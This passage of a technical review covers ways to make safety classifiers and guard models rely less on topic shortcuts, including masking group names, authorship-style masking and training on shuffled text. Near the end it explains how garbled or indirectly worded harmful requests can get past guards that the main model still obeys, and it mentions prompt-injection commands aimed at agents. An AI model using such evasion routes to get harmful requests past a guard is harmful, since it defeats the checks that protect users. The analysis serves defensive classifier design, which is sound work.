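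A developer who masks group names wants to lower their sufficiency but may lower their necessity too. In the training data, "I hate women" becomes "I hate BLANK" and is still labelled hateful. "I hate oranges" is labelled harmless and stays unchanged, because oranges aren't on the list of groups. The detector can learn that "I hate" is hateful before a placeholder and harmless before an ordinary noun. When a real user writes "I hate women", the detector may then label it harmless, because "women" is an ordinary noun and not a placeholder. What BERT learned about the word in pretraining may prevent some of these errors, but the labelled examples no longer help.

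Masking group names in live posts as well would remove this mismatch. The masked text would show that a post named a group, but not which one. The detector then couldn't treat the word "Muslims" differently from the word "women", but it might still flag harmless posts because they name a group.

In *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022) also masked group names in the training text. Two of their three bias scores got worse at their main setting, although they report in the abstract that masking reduced bias. The score for separating toxic from normal posts about the same group fell from 0.761 to 0.730. The score closest to a test of false positives, which measures how well the model ranks normal posts that mention a group below toxic posts that don't, fell from 0.713 to 0.703. These drops are weak evidence against the much larger effect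 Ramponi and Tonelli found, because they are small and the paper doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

### Penalising the word instead of hiding it

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, left the group names in the text and penalised the detector for reacting to them in isolation. They first estimated the importance of a word $w$ in a text $x$:

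$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big]$$

Here $s(x)$ is the detector's hate score and $s(x \setminus w)$ is the score with the word blanked out. The average runs over many versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the words around $w$, so $\phi$ measures what the word contributes regardless of its neighbours. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

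where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions, $S$ is a list of 25 group names and $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. A detector can keep this term low and still react to "Muslims" next to an insult, because the penalty applies only to the word's effect averaged over many contexts.

Kennedy and colleagues compared the penalty with deleting the 25 names from both the training and the test posts. They measured false positives on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the names, assuming that the articles were free of hate speech. The table gives results for BERT trained on Gab, averaged over ten runs.

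| Training method | Hateful posts caught | Flags that were correct | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.8% | 69.9% | 22.2% |
| Group names deleted | 60.1% | 67.6% | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty ($\alpha$ = 0.1) | 69.0% | 70.2% | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty ($\alpha$ = 1) | 69.4% | 64.3% | 9.9% |

Deletion more than halved false positives on news articles, but it raised the share of hateful posts missed from about 33% to 40%. The strong penalty reduced false positives on news just as much without missing more hate, but a larger share of its flags on Gab were wrong. The weak penalty did at least as well as ordinary training on every measure, but it removed only about a quarter of the false positives on news.

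Individual runs differed by around seven points in the share of hate caught, so deletion probably increased missed hate, but this isn't certain. On Stormfront, deletion didn't increase missed hate, but it barely reduced false positives on news (from 7.7% to 7.5%). The strong penalty reduced them to 4.6%. The penalty looks like the better choice for a developer who has a list of group names and can change the training procedure. Kennedy and colleagues didn't test a placeholder, so the comparison is only with deletion.

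### Masking before the labels arrive

BERT learns language by predicting hidden words from their context, before it sees any labels for hate. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, argues that this pretraining already weakens shortcuts based on single words. A model trained to predict where "Muslims" might appear has learned a good deal about the surrounding text, so when it is then trained on labels, it can learn from that context as easily as from the word. Chiang's basic proof assumes that the context alone determines the right label. This assumption fails for "I hate BLANK", where the label depends on the missing word, but Chiang shows that similar results can hold under other assumptions about how words and labels are related.

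In the experiment, Chiang varied how pretraining treated group names, then trained each model to detect hate in the usual way.

| Group names during pretraining | False positives on posts that name a group | F1 on all posts |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 46.3% | 80.3 |
| Never hidden | 32.5% | 79.8 |
| Hidden as often as other words | 25.1% | 78.5 |
| Always replaced by a symbol for unknown words | 21.7% | 77.8 |

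In a control run, Chiang left the same number of random words unhidden instead of the group names. False positives were 25.7%, so training the model to guess the names themselves does seem to matter. However, F1 falls each time false positives fall, much as it did when Ramponi and Tonelli masked names at the later stage. The size of the effect in practice is also uncertain. Models trained on the full data had shown little of this bias, so Chiang kept only the hateful training posts that named a group, which exaggerated the shortcut.

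### Reweighting and relabelling

A developer can also leave every word in place and change how much each example counts. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried this for thousands of words at once, in tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one dataset, "nobody" appeared in 2,368 examples labelled as contradictions and only 13 with any other label. The researchers gave more weight to examples that paired a word with a rare label for it, like those 13, so that words predicted labels less well.

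The trained models were somewhat less biased but still clearly relied on the same words. One likely reason is that reweighting adds no new examples, and the 13 containing "nobody" show few of the ways people use the word. Reweighting also strengthened the link between some pairs of words and the labels. Dixon and colleagues avoided the lack of variety by adding new text, but these studies didn't test the two methods on the same data, so their results can't be compared directly.

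Detectors are more likely to flag African American English as offensive. Masking group names doesn't fix this, because the shortcut is based on dialect and not on a list of words. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) describes how the developers of a detector called ToxDect-roberta tried to address the problem. Filtering the data and changing the training method had limited success. Rewriting tweets in white-aligned English with GPT-3 worked better. If a tweet labelled toxic no longer seemed toxic after the rewrite, the developers changed its label. This method uses paraphrase to correct the labels, whereas most of the methods above change the text or its weight.

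### Group names and guard models

Jin and colleagues also tested whether larger models still react to group names. They filled each of 333 sentence templates with seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. Only the group changed, so a fair detector should give all seven versions the same score, but none of the models did. The models tended to score sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims higher than the rest, and sentences about women and disabled people lower. ToxDect-roberta, whose developers had set out to reduce this bias, had the largest gap, scoring sentences about Black people 33.9 percentage points above the typical version of the same sentence.

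Llama Guard 3, from 2024, did better, and its 8-billion-parameter version outperformed the 1-billion-parameter one. On a separate set of more natural sentences, the larger version caught 99% of hate against Muslims and gay people but only 83% against women and 79% against immigrants. Of the texts about Black people that it flagged, 12% were not hateful, compared with at most 1% for the other groups. So the model reacts too strongly to one group name and perhaps too weakly to others. Masking every group name in its training data might reduce the first error but could easily make the second worse.

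Jin and colleagues measured how far each group's name raised or lowered a model's scores, then subtracted that effect. With Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Jigsaw and Google, the correction increased the share of hate against women that the model caught from 62% to 78%, while the share of its flags that were correct fell only from 98% to 95%. The correction hardly affected Llama Guard 3, because most of its scores are close to 0 or 1, and a small adjustment rarely moves them across the cut-off.

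The models also confused hate with negative emotion, and sometimes flagged posts that expressed anger or sadness about hate speech. Masking the group's name wouldn't solve this, because the angry words would remain.

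## Authorship identification: hiding content so that only style remains

Hate speech researchers usually mask a short list of words, but researchers who identify the writers of anonymous texts have sometimes hidden about half of a text. They want a system to recognise style, meaning a writer's habits of wording, grammar and punctuation. But writers also have favourite subjects, so a system can tell a football columnist from a political one without learning how either of them writes. A safety classifier can similarly rely on topic instead of learning to recognise harm. Hiding the topic has often helped simple authorship models that count words or characters, but it has mostly hurt those built on pretrained language models.

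### Recognising the subject instead of the writer

Haining Wang's survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes an experiment with parallel Bible translations, which give the same content in different styles. This let the experimenters control how well content predicted the right answer. They trained a classifier built on RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on texts where content predicted the answer perfectly. It was 94.9% accurate on test texts where this was still true, but only 55.3% accurate on texts where content did not help and guessing would score 50%. A classifier trained on texts where content did not predict the answer scored about 87% on both tests. The styles could therefore be told apart, but the first classifier had mostly learned the content.

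In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) test why a system picks the wrong author. They divide the writers into two groups. In training, the first group's articles might all be about politics and the second group's all about society. The groups then swap topics for testing. A system that picks someone from the other group has probably followed the topic, while one that picks the wrong person from the right group has probably failed to capture the style.

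BERT and RoBERTa did worse on this task than counts of short word sequences. This is weak evidence against pretrained models, because the collection had just 508 articles. One of the two set-ups trained only a final layer and left the pretrained model unchanged.

### Text distortion and POSNoise

In 2017 Efstathios Stamatatos introduced text distortion, which keeps the most common words in English and replaces every other word with asterisks. It also hides the values of numbers but keeps punctuation. The reasoning is that common words such as "the" and "to" mostly carry grammar, while rarer words carry content.

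In *POSNoise*, Halvani and Graner (2021) chose which words to keep by function instead of frequency. Their list includes conjunctions, prepositions, pronouns, verbs with little meaning of their own such as "get" and "make", and linking phrases such as "of course". POSNoise replaces most other words with a symbol for their part of speech, so the masked text still shows where a noun was but not which noun.

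The table shows both methods on one of Halvani and Graner's example sentences, with words in place of the symbols.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Therefore we add another operator to erase this function. |
| Text distortion, keeping 170 common words | BLANK we BLANK another BLANK to BLANK this BLANK. |
| POSNoise | Therefore we VERB another NOUN to VERB this NOUN. |

Text distortion that keeps only the 170 most common words hides "therefore", although starting sentences with it is a habit that might identify a writer. A longer list would keep "therefore", but also words like "system" and "data". When Halvani and Graner lengthened the list, author verification (deciding whether two texts have the same author) became more accurate, but so did a classifier that sorted texts by topic. This suggests that some of the improvement in verification came from topic.

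Neither method hides topic completely, because even small grammatical words vary with the subject. Halvani and Graner's topic classifier, using function words alone, put 70% of BBC news articles in the right one of five subjects, where guessing would get about 20%. Choosing features more selectively can hide more of the topic. Wang describes a Greek study in which researchers compared newspaper articles by two authors using only 22 measures chosen to be neutral about topic. Accuracy at classifying topic fell from 79.5% to 49%, which was no better than guessing. Accuracy at identifying the author fell only from 96% to 93%, though telling two authors apart is an easy task.

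### Where masking helped

Stamatatos tested text distortion on a collection of *Guardian* opinion articles and book reviews. It raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% when the topic changed between training and test, and from 39.4% to 58.9% when the genre changed. On a different collection, where all the articles shared a topic, it lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 78.2%. Content words help a model identify a writer who stays on the same subject but mislead it when the writer moves to a new one.

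Sundararajan and Woodard (2018), in *What constitutes "style" in authorship attribution?*, masked one part of speech at a time to find out which words matter. For each author, they built a simple model that predicts every character from the few before it, then attributed each new text to the author whose model predicted it best. The table gives accuracy on a *Guardian* collection by 13 writers and on posts and reviews by 674 users of the film site IMDb.

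| Words masked | *Guardian*, new topic | *Guardian*, new genre | IMDb, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 69.8% | 64.8% |
| Proper nouns | 80.3% | 82.6% | 58.4% |
| All common nouns | 69.1% | 71.4% | 50.5% |
| Only topical common nouns | 73.1% | 73.0% | 62.3% |
| Verbs | 67.3% | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| Adjectives | 69.5% | 69.8% | 63.3% |

Masking proper nouns, such as names of people and places, gave the largest gains on the *Guardian* texts. Masking all common nouns hardly changed accuracy on new topics and lowered it by 14.3 points on IMDb. Some common nouns seem to reflect style, because masking only the topical ones worked better on all three tests. That advantage may be slightly exaggerated, since the researchers reported the best of several settings for choosing topical words. The genre results seem to rest on only 63 book reviews, because the scores match fractions of 63.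 If so, masking proper nouns raised the number of correctly attributed reviews by eight, and masking all common nouns raised it by one.

POSNoise did better than text distortion in 34 of 42 comparisons across six verification methods and seven collections of text. But as Wang points out, most of its scores were lower than those for unmasked text. In a later study, POSNoise improved a grammar-based model on all 12 collections tested, by 0.5 to 8 percentage points.

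### Where masking hurt

Newer systems turn each text into a list of numbers, called a representation. Training moves texts by the same author closer together and texts by different authors further apart, so the system can search for an author by finding the nearest texts. Many of these systems start from a pretrained language model.

In *Separating Style from Substance*, Fincke and Boschee (2024) trained RoBERTa in this way, once on ordinary text and once on text with content words replaced by their parts of speech. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) compares several masks across languages. Wang also reports a study that masked every content word in Amazon reviews. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100, but the three studies used different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

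| Test | Words masked | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fincke and Boschee, new genre | Content words, by part of speech | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| Fincke and Boschee, same genre | Content words, by part of speech | 57.0 | 45.9 |
| Multilingual study | Chosen with a list of function words | 22.6 | 10.3 |
| Multilingual study | Chosen by part of speech | 22.6 | 19.1 |
| Multilingual study | Likely content words, chosen by probability | 22.6 | 24.7 |
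| Amazon reviews | All content words | 83.1 | 78.6 |

The only gain came from masking 20% of the text, with the words chosen by probability. Wang concludes from studies like these that masking can help simple models when the topic changes, but that learned representations lose accuracy when fixed rules determine what is hidden.

The split between the two kinds of model has exceptions. Wang lists the POSNoise losses alongside those for learned representations, but all six methods that Halvani and Graner tested were simple methods based on words or characters. Wang also mentions neural models that did better, and transferred better to a dark-web forum, after researchers removed names from the text and separated topic from style more carefully in the data. Removing names may therefore help both kinds of model, as long as most of the other content words stay.

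### Possible explanations

Masking may remove too much of the writer's style along with the topic. Preferring "big" to "large" is a matter of style, but POSNoise replaces both words with the same symbol. On the Amazon reviews, a model that saw only content words scored 79.5, slightly more than the 78.6 of a model that saw everything except content words. Content words clearly help to identify reviewers, but these scores don't separate the effect of word choice from that of the products people buy.

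This can't fully explain the split, because simple models can use word choice too. Pretraining may explain more of it. RoBERTa learned from ordinary sentences, which look very different from text full of part-of-speech symbols. Fincke and Boschee had to add these symbols to its vocabulary. A model that only counts characters has no pretraining to disrupt. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, avoided using POSNoise with their neural models as a precaution against such disruption, but they didn't test this explanation.

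One experiment suggests that training on masked text and testing on ordinary text need not reduce accuracy much. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues masked nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which made up nearly half of the training text, and then tested the representations on unmasked text. Accuracy changed only a little, and sometimes rose. The results were very similar when they replaced each part of speech with its own made-up word instead of using one placeholder for everything.

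Masking only the nouns in a training collection of fan fiction improved accuracy on all three test collections, including Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. The fan fiction collection was comparatively small and covered a narrow range of topics. The researchers suggest that when accuracy improved, the lack of content words had forced the model to find features that carried over better to other text. Masking may therefore be most useful when the training data is narrow, as safety data often is.

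The loss also depends on the kind of test. Fincke and Boschee's model lost 11.1 points when the genre stayed the same but only 2.6 when it changed. Sundararajan and Woodard's simple model similarly lost more on IMDb than on the *Guardian* texts. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to try several masks on both simple and pretrained models, using one collection in which the topic changes between training and test. Wang found no study that had done this.

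### Changing the pairs instead of the words

Fincke and Boschee got much better results by leaving the text unchanged and choosing the training examples more carefully. For each author, they picked the two documents that differed most in subject, so that the model couldn't match them by topic. They also grouped different authors who had written similar documents, so that the model couldn't use topic to tell them apart.

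The method raised the score on new genres from 22.5 to 36.7, and on the same genre from 57.0 to 66.4, although it used only about half of the available authors. Most of the improvement on new genres came from grouping similar documents by different authors. With that grouping but each author's two documents chosen at random, the score on new genres was 31.1, and the score on the same genre was 71.3, higher than the full method's 66.4.

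### What carries over to safety classifiers

Style can survive the removal of content because it shows in punctuation, grammar and small words, which the masks leave in place. Using the same masks on a safety classifier's training data would often remove the harmful act along with the topic. For example, POSNoise would turn both "How do I poison my neighbour?" and "How do I thank my neighbour?" into "How do I VERB my NOUN?" The two requests need opposite labels, but no classifier could tell the masked versions apart. Text distortion would have the same result.

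Masking only names is less destructive and works for newspaper columnists, whose style doesn't depend on which politician they write about. It may not be safe for harmful requests, because the danger of a request may well depend on which chemical it names. Hiding the target of an insult can also hide the hate, as in the "I hate BLANK" example. Guard models are pretrained language models, so masking may cause the losses seen in learned representations. Authorship studies didn't test harm classifiers, so they can't show how large those losses would be.

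Prompt injection may be a closer match, because a command keeps its grammatical form when its content words are masked. But "Delete the files" and "Bring a laptop" are both commands, and only the first is likely to be an attack on an AI agent. A detector trained on masked text could easily learn to flag every instruction.

The topic-swapping test is easier to apply to safety classifiers than the masks are. A developer could train a classifier on harmful requests about chemistry and harmless ones about cars, then test it on harmful requests about cars and harmless ones about chemistry. A classifier that had learned only the topic would get nearly every answer wrong, while one that judged the act would get most right. Running the test on one classifier trained on masked text and another trained on the original would show whether masking had reduced reliance on topic and whether the masked-text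 classifier could still recognise harm.

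## Shuffled words: training on text that no longer means anything

Unlike masking, shuffling keeps every word of a text, so it can't hide the topic. It might still be useful in training if it taught a classifier that the same words can mean different things in a different order. Gupta and colleagues found that language models of BERT's generation mostly ignored word order, but could learn to reject shuffled text with a small loss of accuracy. Their study doesn't test whether that training would also make a safety classifier rely less on topic.

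### Text with no right label

Gupta and colleagues define a destructive transformation by imagining an ideal judge $f$, which gives every meaningful text $x$ its correct label from a set $Y$. A transformation $\pi$ is destructive when

$$x' = \pi(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \text{ is undefined,}$$

so that no label in $Y$ is right for the new text. A real classifier has no equivalent of "undefined". It gives a label to any string of words, and the researchers wanted to know which label it gives to nonsense, and how confidently.

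The experiments used nine transformations. Four change the order of the words: sorting them alphabetically, reversing them, shuffling them so that no two neighbouring words stay together, and, for tasks that compare two texts, replacing one text with a sorted copy of the other. Another four estimate how much each word affects the model's prediction. One of these deletes the less important half of the words, one replaces that half with random words, one replaces it with repeats of an important word, and one replaces one of two texts with a single word from the other. The ninth uses a crude translation system that strings together phrases typical of one label.

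Crowd workers checked 100 texts from each transformation, along with 900 unaltered ones. They judged 94% of the shuffled texts incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the originals. The figure was lower for texts with deleted words (86%) and for those produced by the translation system (80%), so some of those texts may still have had a correct label. Workers also did the original tasks on garbled text, guessing where necessary. Their accuracy fell close to chance, from 77% to 35% at judging whether one sentence follows from another and from 83% to 49% at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

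### The same answers from scrambled sentences

The garbled text was much less difficult for the models. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave a shuffled text the same label as the original, and the average probability it assigned to its predictions.

| Task | Same label by chance | Same label after shuffling | Confidence on shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 33% | 79.4% | 94.9% |
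| The same task (SNLI) | 33% | 81.1% | 92.5% |
| Are two Quora questions duplicates? | 50% | 88.4% | 98.8% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 50% | 80.4% | 97.7% |
| Is a film review positive? | 50% | 84.8% | 99.2% |

In one example, RoBERTa assigned a 97% probability that "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the" followed from a sentence about reviewing history. A larger version of RoBERTa was no better at detecting nonsense. Standard methods for making a model's confidence match its accuracy didn't help much either.

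Gupta and colleagues then reversed the experiment, training models only on shuffled text and testing them on ordinary sentences. Accuracy on film reviews was 92.0%, compared with 94.0% after normal training. On MNLI, the shuffled-text model reached at least 97% of the normal score. A model can therefore do well on these tests without being trained on any grammatical examples of the task.

The researchers blame accidental correlations in the training data, but that explanation fits some tasks better than others. *Out of Order* (2020) found that 84% of correct predictions about film reviews stayed the same after the words were shuffled, and linked this to single telling words such as "thrilling". In 94% of the cases examined where the most important word was negative, the review was negative too. Such a word is good evidence in any order, so a model can reasonably rely on it. It is much harder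 to defend a model's near-certainty that one sentence follows from another when shuffling has left the second ungrammatical.

Sensitivity to order also depends on the task. In *ShufText* (2021), Taware, Varat and colleagues shuffled only the test texts that each model had classified correctly. After shuffling, BERT gave the same answer for 83% of film reviews but 67% of questions, which it had to sort by the kind of answer they need, such as a place or a number. Two older types of network, without BERT's long pretraining, gave the same answer for 86% to 94% of the texts.

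Shuffling is a useful way to test a benchmark, whatever its value in training. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, shuffled the words in the answers to questions about causes and effects, and RoBERTa still picked the right one of two answers 78% of the time. They then split the questions into those that most of their models could solve in this form and those that most could not. Models trained on up to 100 ordinary examples scored 82% to 88% on the first group and only 54% to 58% on the second, where guessing would score 50%. Some questions in the second group may be harder for other reasons. Still, a developer could split a safety benchmark in the same way, and a classifier that did well only on the first group would probably be relying on vocabulary.

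### What to teach a model about nonsense

The simplest option is to keep the original label, but as the first section explained, this trains the classifier to judge by vocabulary. The models trained only on shuffled text readily learned to do this.

Keeping the label makes more sense when the meaning survives. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained chatbots on instructions with deleted, replaced, misspelt or partly shuffled words, and left the expected answers unchanged. Most of the changes affected about a quarter of the words in an instruction. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.0 on a set of hard reasoning tasks after training on the original instructions, and 66.2 when every instruction was altered. But it scored 66.0, 62.7 and 62.9 when a quarter, half and three quarters of the instructions were altered, so some of the gain may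 be noise. The result also may not apply to safety classifiers, because a chatbot can misread an instruction slightly and still write a good answer, while a classifier's label may depend on the one word that moved.

A second option is to train the model to be unsure about nonsense. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_D - \lambda \sum_{x' \in D'} H\big(p(\cdot \mid x')\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

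where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the ordinary loss on the real examples $D$, $D'$ is the set of scrambled ones, $p$ gives the model's probabilities for each label and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, a prediction of 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit, while 99% to 1% has only 0.08 bits. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the model becomes less certain about nonsense. (Gupta and colleagues print a plus sign, which would reward certainty and must be a slip.)

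They took the idea from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, who made their nonsense by a different method called input reduction. The importance of a word $x_i$ is the drop in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Input reduction removes the word least important to the model's answer, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats this for as long as the answer stays the same. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 78% to 91%. On average, questions about a passage shrank to 2.3 words, and sentences in the SNLI task to 1.5.

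Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to be unsure about the reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary examples was almost unchanged on two tasks and rose by 0.6 points on the third. Input reduction now stopped at an average of 5.0 words for the questions, but at only 2.2 for the SNLI sentences. Fine-tuning on texts shortened at random to the same lengths brought no improvement. This suggests that the most useful nonsense texts contain the words a model relies on too heavily. In a safety classifier, the last word left would often be a trigger word or the name of a topic.

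The third option is to add a new label, "invalid", and give it to all the scrambled texts. Gupta and colleagues compared this with the entropy method, for which they counted a text as rejected if the model's confidence fell below a threshold. They tested both methods on nonsense text from all nine transformations.

| Task | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, entropy term | Nonsense caught, entropy term | Accuracy, "invalid" label | Nonsense caught, "invalid" label |
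|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.3% | 86.1% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 97.1% |
| SNLI | 90.9% | 89.7% | 93.5% | 90.9% | 98.4% |
| Quora duplicates | 90.7% | 90.3% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| Paraphrases | 89.5% | 88.2% | 99.4% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| Film reviews | 94.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 96.4% |

The "invalid" label caught more nonsense on every task. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on MNLI and 1.3 on film reviews, so the abstract's description of the remedy as free of any loss in performance is a little generous. The entropy method lowered accuracy by more than a point on four of the five tasks. Applying a threshold to the original model, without further training, caught only 29% to 58% of the nonsense, because the model was nearly as confident about nonsense as about real sentences.

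A model that learns to reject one kind of nonsense doesn't always reject another. A model trained to reject only shuffled text also caught nearly all the sorted and reversed text, but only 33% of the texts with half their words deleted. A model trained to reject text with deleted words caught 94% of the shuffled texts.

Pretraining seems to matter as well. When Taware and colleagues added a label for shuffled text, BERT recognised 98% of the shuffled film reviews, and its accuracy on real ones fell by less than one percentage point. One of the older networks recognised only 33%, and its accuracy on real reviews fell from 80% to 68%. A model that makes little use of word order can't easily separate a review from its shuffled copy, because the same words are evidence for both labels.

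### From rejecting nonsense to judging real sentences

A classifier can learn to recognise scrambled text perfectly and still judge all other text by topic. In the first section's imaginary training set, the rule "biology means harmful" gave the right label for 940 of 1,000 texts. Suppose the developer adds a shuffled copy of each text with the label "invalid". The rule "if the text is scrambled, it is invalid; otherwise, biology means harmful" gives the right label for 1,940 of the 2,000. The classifier learns to detect scrambling, but the topic rule works as well as before on the original texts because their labels haven't changed. The same problem applies to the entropy method, which trains the classifier to be unsure about shuffled text instead of labelling it "invalid".

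The accuracy figures above can't show whether this happened. Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary examples from the same collections as the training data, where a shortcut that worked in training would usually work again.

Some evidence comes from a harder test in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) trained BERT with one "invalid" example, made by shuffling single words or blocks of two or three, for every real one. They then tested it on well-formed sentence pairs designed to catch models that assume a sentence follows from another if its words all appear there. For example, "The pilot slept" doesn't follow from "The nurse beside the pilot slept", although it copies the last three words.

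On pairs of this kind where the second sentence didn't follow from the first, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1%. Where the second sentence was a complete clause of the first, as in "If the pilot slept, the nurse drove", accuracy rose from 2.7% to 11.5%. Accuracy on pairs where the second sentence did follow stayed above 99% for both types. Training on nonsense can improve judgments about real sentences, though the two scores that rose are below the 50% that guessing would give.

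The gain may not extend to classifiers that judge by topic. The shortcut in this test is to ignore word order, which shuffled examples discourage. A safety classifier might benefit in the same way on "How do I stop my neighbour poisoning my dog?", which has nearly the same words as a request for help with the poisoning. But a question about how vaccine makers weaken a virus uses different words from a request for help making a virus spread, and a classifier could take account of word order in both and still flag them because they contain "virus".

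How a developer teaches the distinction matters too. Al-Negheimish and colleagues also tried training BERT first to tell real Wikipedia sentences from shuffled ones, and then to answer questions about a passage. The finished model still gave the same answers to shuffled questions as to real ones, so the first stage seemed to have no effect.

### Word order in newer models

Guard models are now usually much larger than BERT, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that large models can still get a lot of information from shuffled text. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three models write out their reasoning about a problem, shuffled all the words, and asked each model to answer immediately from its own shuffled reasoning.

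| Model | Maths, original notes | Maths, shuffled | Code, original notes | Code, shuffled | Science, original notes | Science, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 (32 billion parameters) | 78.0% | 77.7% | 55.9% | 0.3% | 58.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 91.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 31.1% | 71.2% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) | 88.7% | 89.7% | 63.5% | 27.2% | 78.8% | 69.7% |

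The maths results are less surprising than they look, because the notes usually contain the answer as a number, which shuffling leaves intact. When the researchers masked all the digits, accuracy fell to zero. Shuffling made every model lose a large share of its accuracy on code, which depends on the order of its parts. A version of OLMo without instruction training tolerated shuffled maths notes equally well, so this tolerance seems to come from pretraining.

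Newer classifiers can also learn from shuffled text. Those in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), which identify the chatbot that wrote a response, were 88.9% accurate with the words shuffled, compared with about 95% when only special characters were removed. Shuffling preserves word choice, which differs between chatbots much as it does between subjects.

Language models can get the gist of scrambled text more easily than they can restore its order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one conventional order. The models often explained the meaning roughly correctly but restored the order in only 12% to 31% of cases. Most did better when they wrote out their reasoning first, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 20% to 62%.

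These results cast doubt on the idea that shuffled text has no right label. People couldn't make sense of the shuffled sentences in Gupta and colleagues' check, but a safety classifier's label has to depend on what the main model could make of them. A capable model might well put the eleven words of the scrambled car request from the first section back in order and answer it. For that model, the text is still a request for help getting into a neighbour's car, so "harmful" is still the right label.

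### Choosing a label for a safety classifier

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial that trains a safety classifier on scrambled text under a separate label and then checks whether it relies less on topic. The nearest case is *AprielGuard* (2025), a guard model whose developers altered some of its training data with typing errors, character substitutions, paraphrases and changes of word order. These changes were meant to preserve the meaning while making the model less sensitive to superficial variation. Because the developers combined them, the model's overall accuracy can't show what the reordering contributed.

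Of the treatments above, the entropy term applied to reduced texts seems the most likely to weaken a topic shortcut. If a classifier flags "How do vaccine makers weaken a virus?" and still flags it when only "virus" is left, training can lower its confidence on that word alone. A developer could arguably go further and label the fragment harmless, since a user who types only "virus" has asked for nothing dangerous. But the classifier could instead learn to be less confident on very short texts and treat full sentences about viruses as before. The developer would need to test it on complete requests, both harmless and harmful, about the same subjects.

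Labelling scrambled harmful text as harmless, on the grounds that it no longer asks for anything, can make a classifier worse at recognising real requests for harm. In the imaginary training set, 450 of the 460 biology texts are harmful, so a classifier that only counts words would put the chance of harm in a biology text at 98%. Adding a shuffled copy of each harmful text, labelled harmless, lowers this to 49%, because there are now 460 harmless biology texts. But every word in a real request for a weapon now appears just as often in a harmless example, so the classifier is also less able to recognise the request.

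A pretrained guard model would probably avoid this loss by learning to detect scrambled text and label it safe. Anyone could then get a harmful request past the guard by garbling it in a way that the main model could still interpret. Labeling all scrambled text harmful would create the opposite shortcut, and the guard would start flagging people who write badly.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports both effects with indirect wording. A guard trained on indirectly worded harmful requests, without matching harmless ones, flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests, up from 0.6% before training. Adding harmless requests in the same range of wordings reduced this to 1.1%. In another version, Karne trained the guard on harmful requests in their original wording and added harmless prompts that sound harmful, many of them indirect. The share of indirect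 harmful requests it caught fell from 42% to 4%. Scrambling is much more conspicuous than indirect wording, so a guard would probably learn a one-sided association with it at least as easily.

An "invalid" label avoids calling nonsense either harmful or harmless, but somebody still has to decide what the system does with text labelled that way. Some of it will come from real users. *Latent Undertow* (2026) cites a finding that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing errors or grammatical noise. Many people also type a few keywords instead of a sentence, paste in error logs or write in a language they are still learning. In Al-Negheimish and colleagues' tests, the share of well-formed examples wrongly rejected ranged from 0.07% to 3.15%. If the system refused everything labelled invalid, even a 1% error rate would be ten times the refusal rate that Anthropic's researchers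 allowed on real conversations when they compared their newer classifiers. Hurried messages are also harder to recognise as valid than careful benchmark sentences.

Blocking all text labelled "invalid" would stop many harmless users, while letting it all through would help people trying to avoid detection. The system could instead ask the user to rephrase, or it could pass the text to a larger model. If the main model answers in plain language, a classifier that reads the answer can judge what the user was asking for in the garbled question.

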